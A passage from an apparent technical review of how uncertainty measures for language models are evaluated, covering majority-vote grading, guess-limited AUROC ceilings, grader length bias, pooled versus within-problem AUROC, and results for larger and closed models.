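The task seems to matter more than the choice between PRR and AUROC. For Qwen3-VL-8B on pet breeds, agreement's implied AUROC also fell, from about 0.64 to 0.59. In the text-only tests, the largest drop that Althoubi reports for agreement on a single benchmark was on MMLU-Pro, which tests broad knowledge as well as reasoning. Agreement's AUROC there fell from 0.852 to 0.723 at 8B and from 0.868 to 0.771 at 32B.

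### Which answer gets the grade

Studies that compare single-run and repeated-run measures often grade them on different answers. Welch and colleagues graded sequence probability, token entropy and the yes-no probe on one generated answer, but graded agreement and Monte Carlo sequence entropy on the majority answer from ten runs. The two kinds of answer were about equally accurate without reasoning, but voting helped more when the models reasoned. On OK-VQA, for example, InternVL3-9B got 43.0% right with one answer and 47.2% with the majority answer.

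This difference in accuracy gives agreement an advantage in AUGRC that doesn't come from ranking. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista with reasoning, the AUGRC was 0.126 for sequence probability and 0.068 for agreement. The accuracy term in the formula is 0.044 for the single answer and 0.035 for the majority answer, so it accounts for about 0.009 of the 0.058 gap.

PRR adjusts for overall accuracy, but the two measures still rank different answers. Voting mainly corrects errors that vary between runs, and agreement is best at flagging those same errors, so grading the majority answer may make agreement look less useful than it would for single answers. Ding's results are consistent with this. On GPQA-Diamond, the correlation between agreement and the share of correct runs rose from 0.34 to 0.54 with chain of thought, a clearer rise than when Ding correlated agreement with whether the majority answer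 was correct. A fairer comparison would apply every measure to the answer that the system will give.

### Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests

A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test will sometimes be right, and its own output can't reveal which guesses were lucky. Althoubi uses this to derive a ceiling on AUROC. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing correctly, and suppose the model knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Then

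a = s + (1 − s) × c, so s = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Ceiling = s / a + ½ × (1 − s) × c / a

The second formula assumes that a perfect confidence score ranks every known answer above every wrong one but can only order lucky and unlucky guesses at random.

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of its usable answers to GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question. On 1,000 such questions, 181 answers would come from knowledge and 819 from guessing, and 205 of the guesses would be right by luck. Knowledge would then account for 47% of the 386 right answers and luck for 53%, which puts the AUROC ceiling at 0.47 + ½ × 0.53 = 0.735. Agreement's AUROC of 0.605 looks close to useless compared with a perfect score of 1, but less so compared with this ceiling.

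Similar scores can also fall different distances below the ceiling. On GPQA-Diamond, agreement's AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.735 with reasoning off and 0.742 with it on. Those figures are practically a tie, as are the 32B model's 0.772 and 0.773, although Althoubi describes this benchmark as a win for the mode without reasoning. But reasoning improved the 8B model's accuracy, which raised its ceiling from 0.838 to 0.902, so agreement was further below the ceiling with reasoning on.

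Althoubi argues that partial knowledge would only lower the true limit, which holds if a model never does worse than chance on any kind of question. But if a model always picks a tempting wrong option on questions it can't solve, it makes no lucky guesses, and a score that identified those questions could in principle reach an AUROC of 1. None of the sixteen combinations of model and benchmark exceeded the calculated ceiling, and the closest was 0.094 below it.

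### Graders that favor short answers

Free-form answers raise a different problem because the software that grades them makes mistakes. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that the effect on AUROC depends on whether those mistakes are related to the confidence score. Unrelated mistakes pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favoring any method. But if the grader and the score share a bias, the score's AUROC is inflated because the score also predicts the grader's mistakes.

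Length is the main example. ROUGE-L, a common grader, compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The answer contains every word of the reference, but only one of the answer's six words matches, so the combined score is 0.29. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the grader marks the answer wrong. Sequence probability also tends to be lower for longer answers, so it appears to have detected an error even though the answer is correct.

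Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with seven graders, on four models and four datasets. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive under graders based on word overlap or embeddings, but came last when a language model did the grading. On 450 answers that people also graded, language-model graders matched the human grades most closely. A language model can still introduce a shared bias if it both grades the answers and supplies the confidence scores.

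This problem should affect the comparisons above only slightly, since most of them use numbers, option letters or very short answers. But Althoubi found that about 7% of Gemma-3-12B's replies on GPQA-Diamond gave a value that matched no option, and the software counted them as wrong. These replies tended to be longer, which makes trace length look like a slightly better confidence score on multiple-choice questions than it is.

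### Better rankings and better decisions

Even an accurately measured AUROC may not apply to the decision at hand. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) points out that computing AUROC over answers pooled from many problems mixes the ability to tell easy problems from hard ones with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on the same problem.

Suppose a model answers an easy problem ten times and gets nine right, with every answer scoring 0.9. It also answers a hard problem ten times and gets one right, with every answer scoring 0.2. Pooled over the twenty answers, AUROC is 0.90. Within each problem it is 0.5, because all the scores are equal. The scores are useful for deciding which problem's answers to withhold, but they can't help choose among the ten answers to the same problem. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* argues that only the within-problem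 AUROC predicts whether weighting votes by confidence will help. That makes it less surprising that weighted voting failed in Althoubi's tests even though several signals had a high pooled AUROC.

Thresholds can also fail on a new family of models even when the measure still ranks answers well. Althoubi fitted a formula combining six signals on the Gemma-3 models and applied it to the Olmo-3 models. Its AUROC was 0.837, close to the 0.870 of a formula fitted on Olmo-3. But its ECE was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for the other formula, so a threshold chosen for one family of models could accept far too many or too few answers from another.

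Whether to accept an answer also depends on what the system would do instead. Ding tested a system that used agreement to choose among three sizes of GPT-4.1, and it was less accurate than always using the middle model (0.36 against 0.40, as quoted by Althoubi). In Ding's main comparison on GPQA-Diamond, the largest model was slightly less accurate than the middle one (48% against 52%), so passing it the uncertain questions could gain little, even if agreement identified them well.

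### Larger and closed models

The main comparisons above use open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Results for larger and closed models cover only some of the measures.

Answer-token probabilities remain useful in larger models that answer without reasoning. Kumaran tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B with thinking off, and two Gemma models on multiple-choice questions. The AUROC of the option letter's probability ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Kumaran did not measure agreement.

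Ding found that chain of thought made agreement better calibrated for GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA-Diamond, lowering its ECE from 0.30 to 0.22. On 50 of the questions, Ding also compared how three measures correlated with correctness. The correlations were 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the model's probability that its answer was true. The margins of error are far too wide to rank the measures, and stated confidence was readable for only 39 questions.

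Closed reasoning models may vary their answers too little between runs for agreement to rank them well. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested several on the American law school admission test, with five runs per question. On an official test of 77 questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the same answer in all five runs on 97.4% of questions, and Claude Opus 4 did so on 94.8%. The errors that remained after voting were the same in every run, so agreement gave them the highest possible confidence.

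Some errors did vary between runs, and voting corrected two of Claude's five wrong first answers. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, it corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made no correct answer wrong, so even a model that is rarely wrong makes some mistakes that a second run can reveal.
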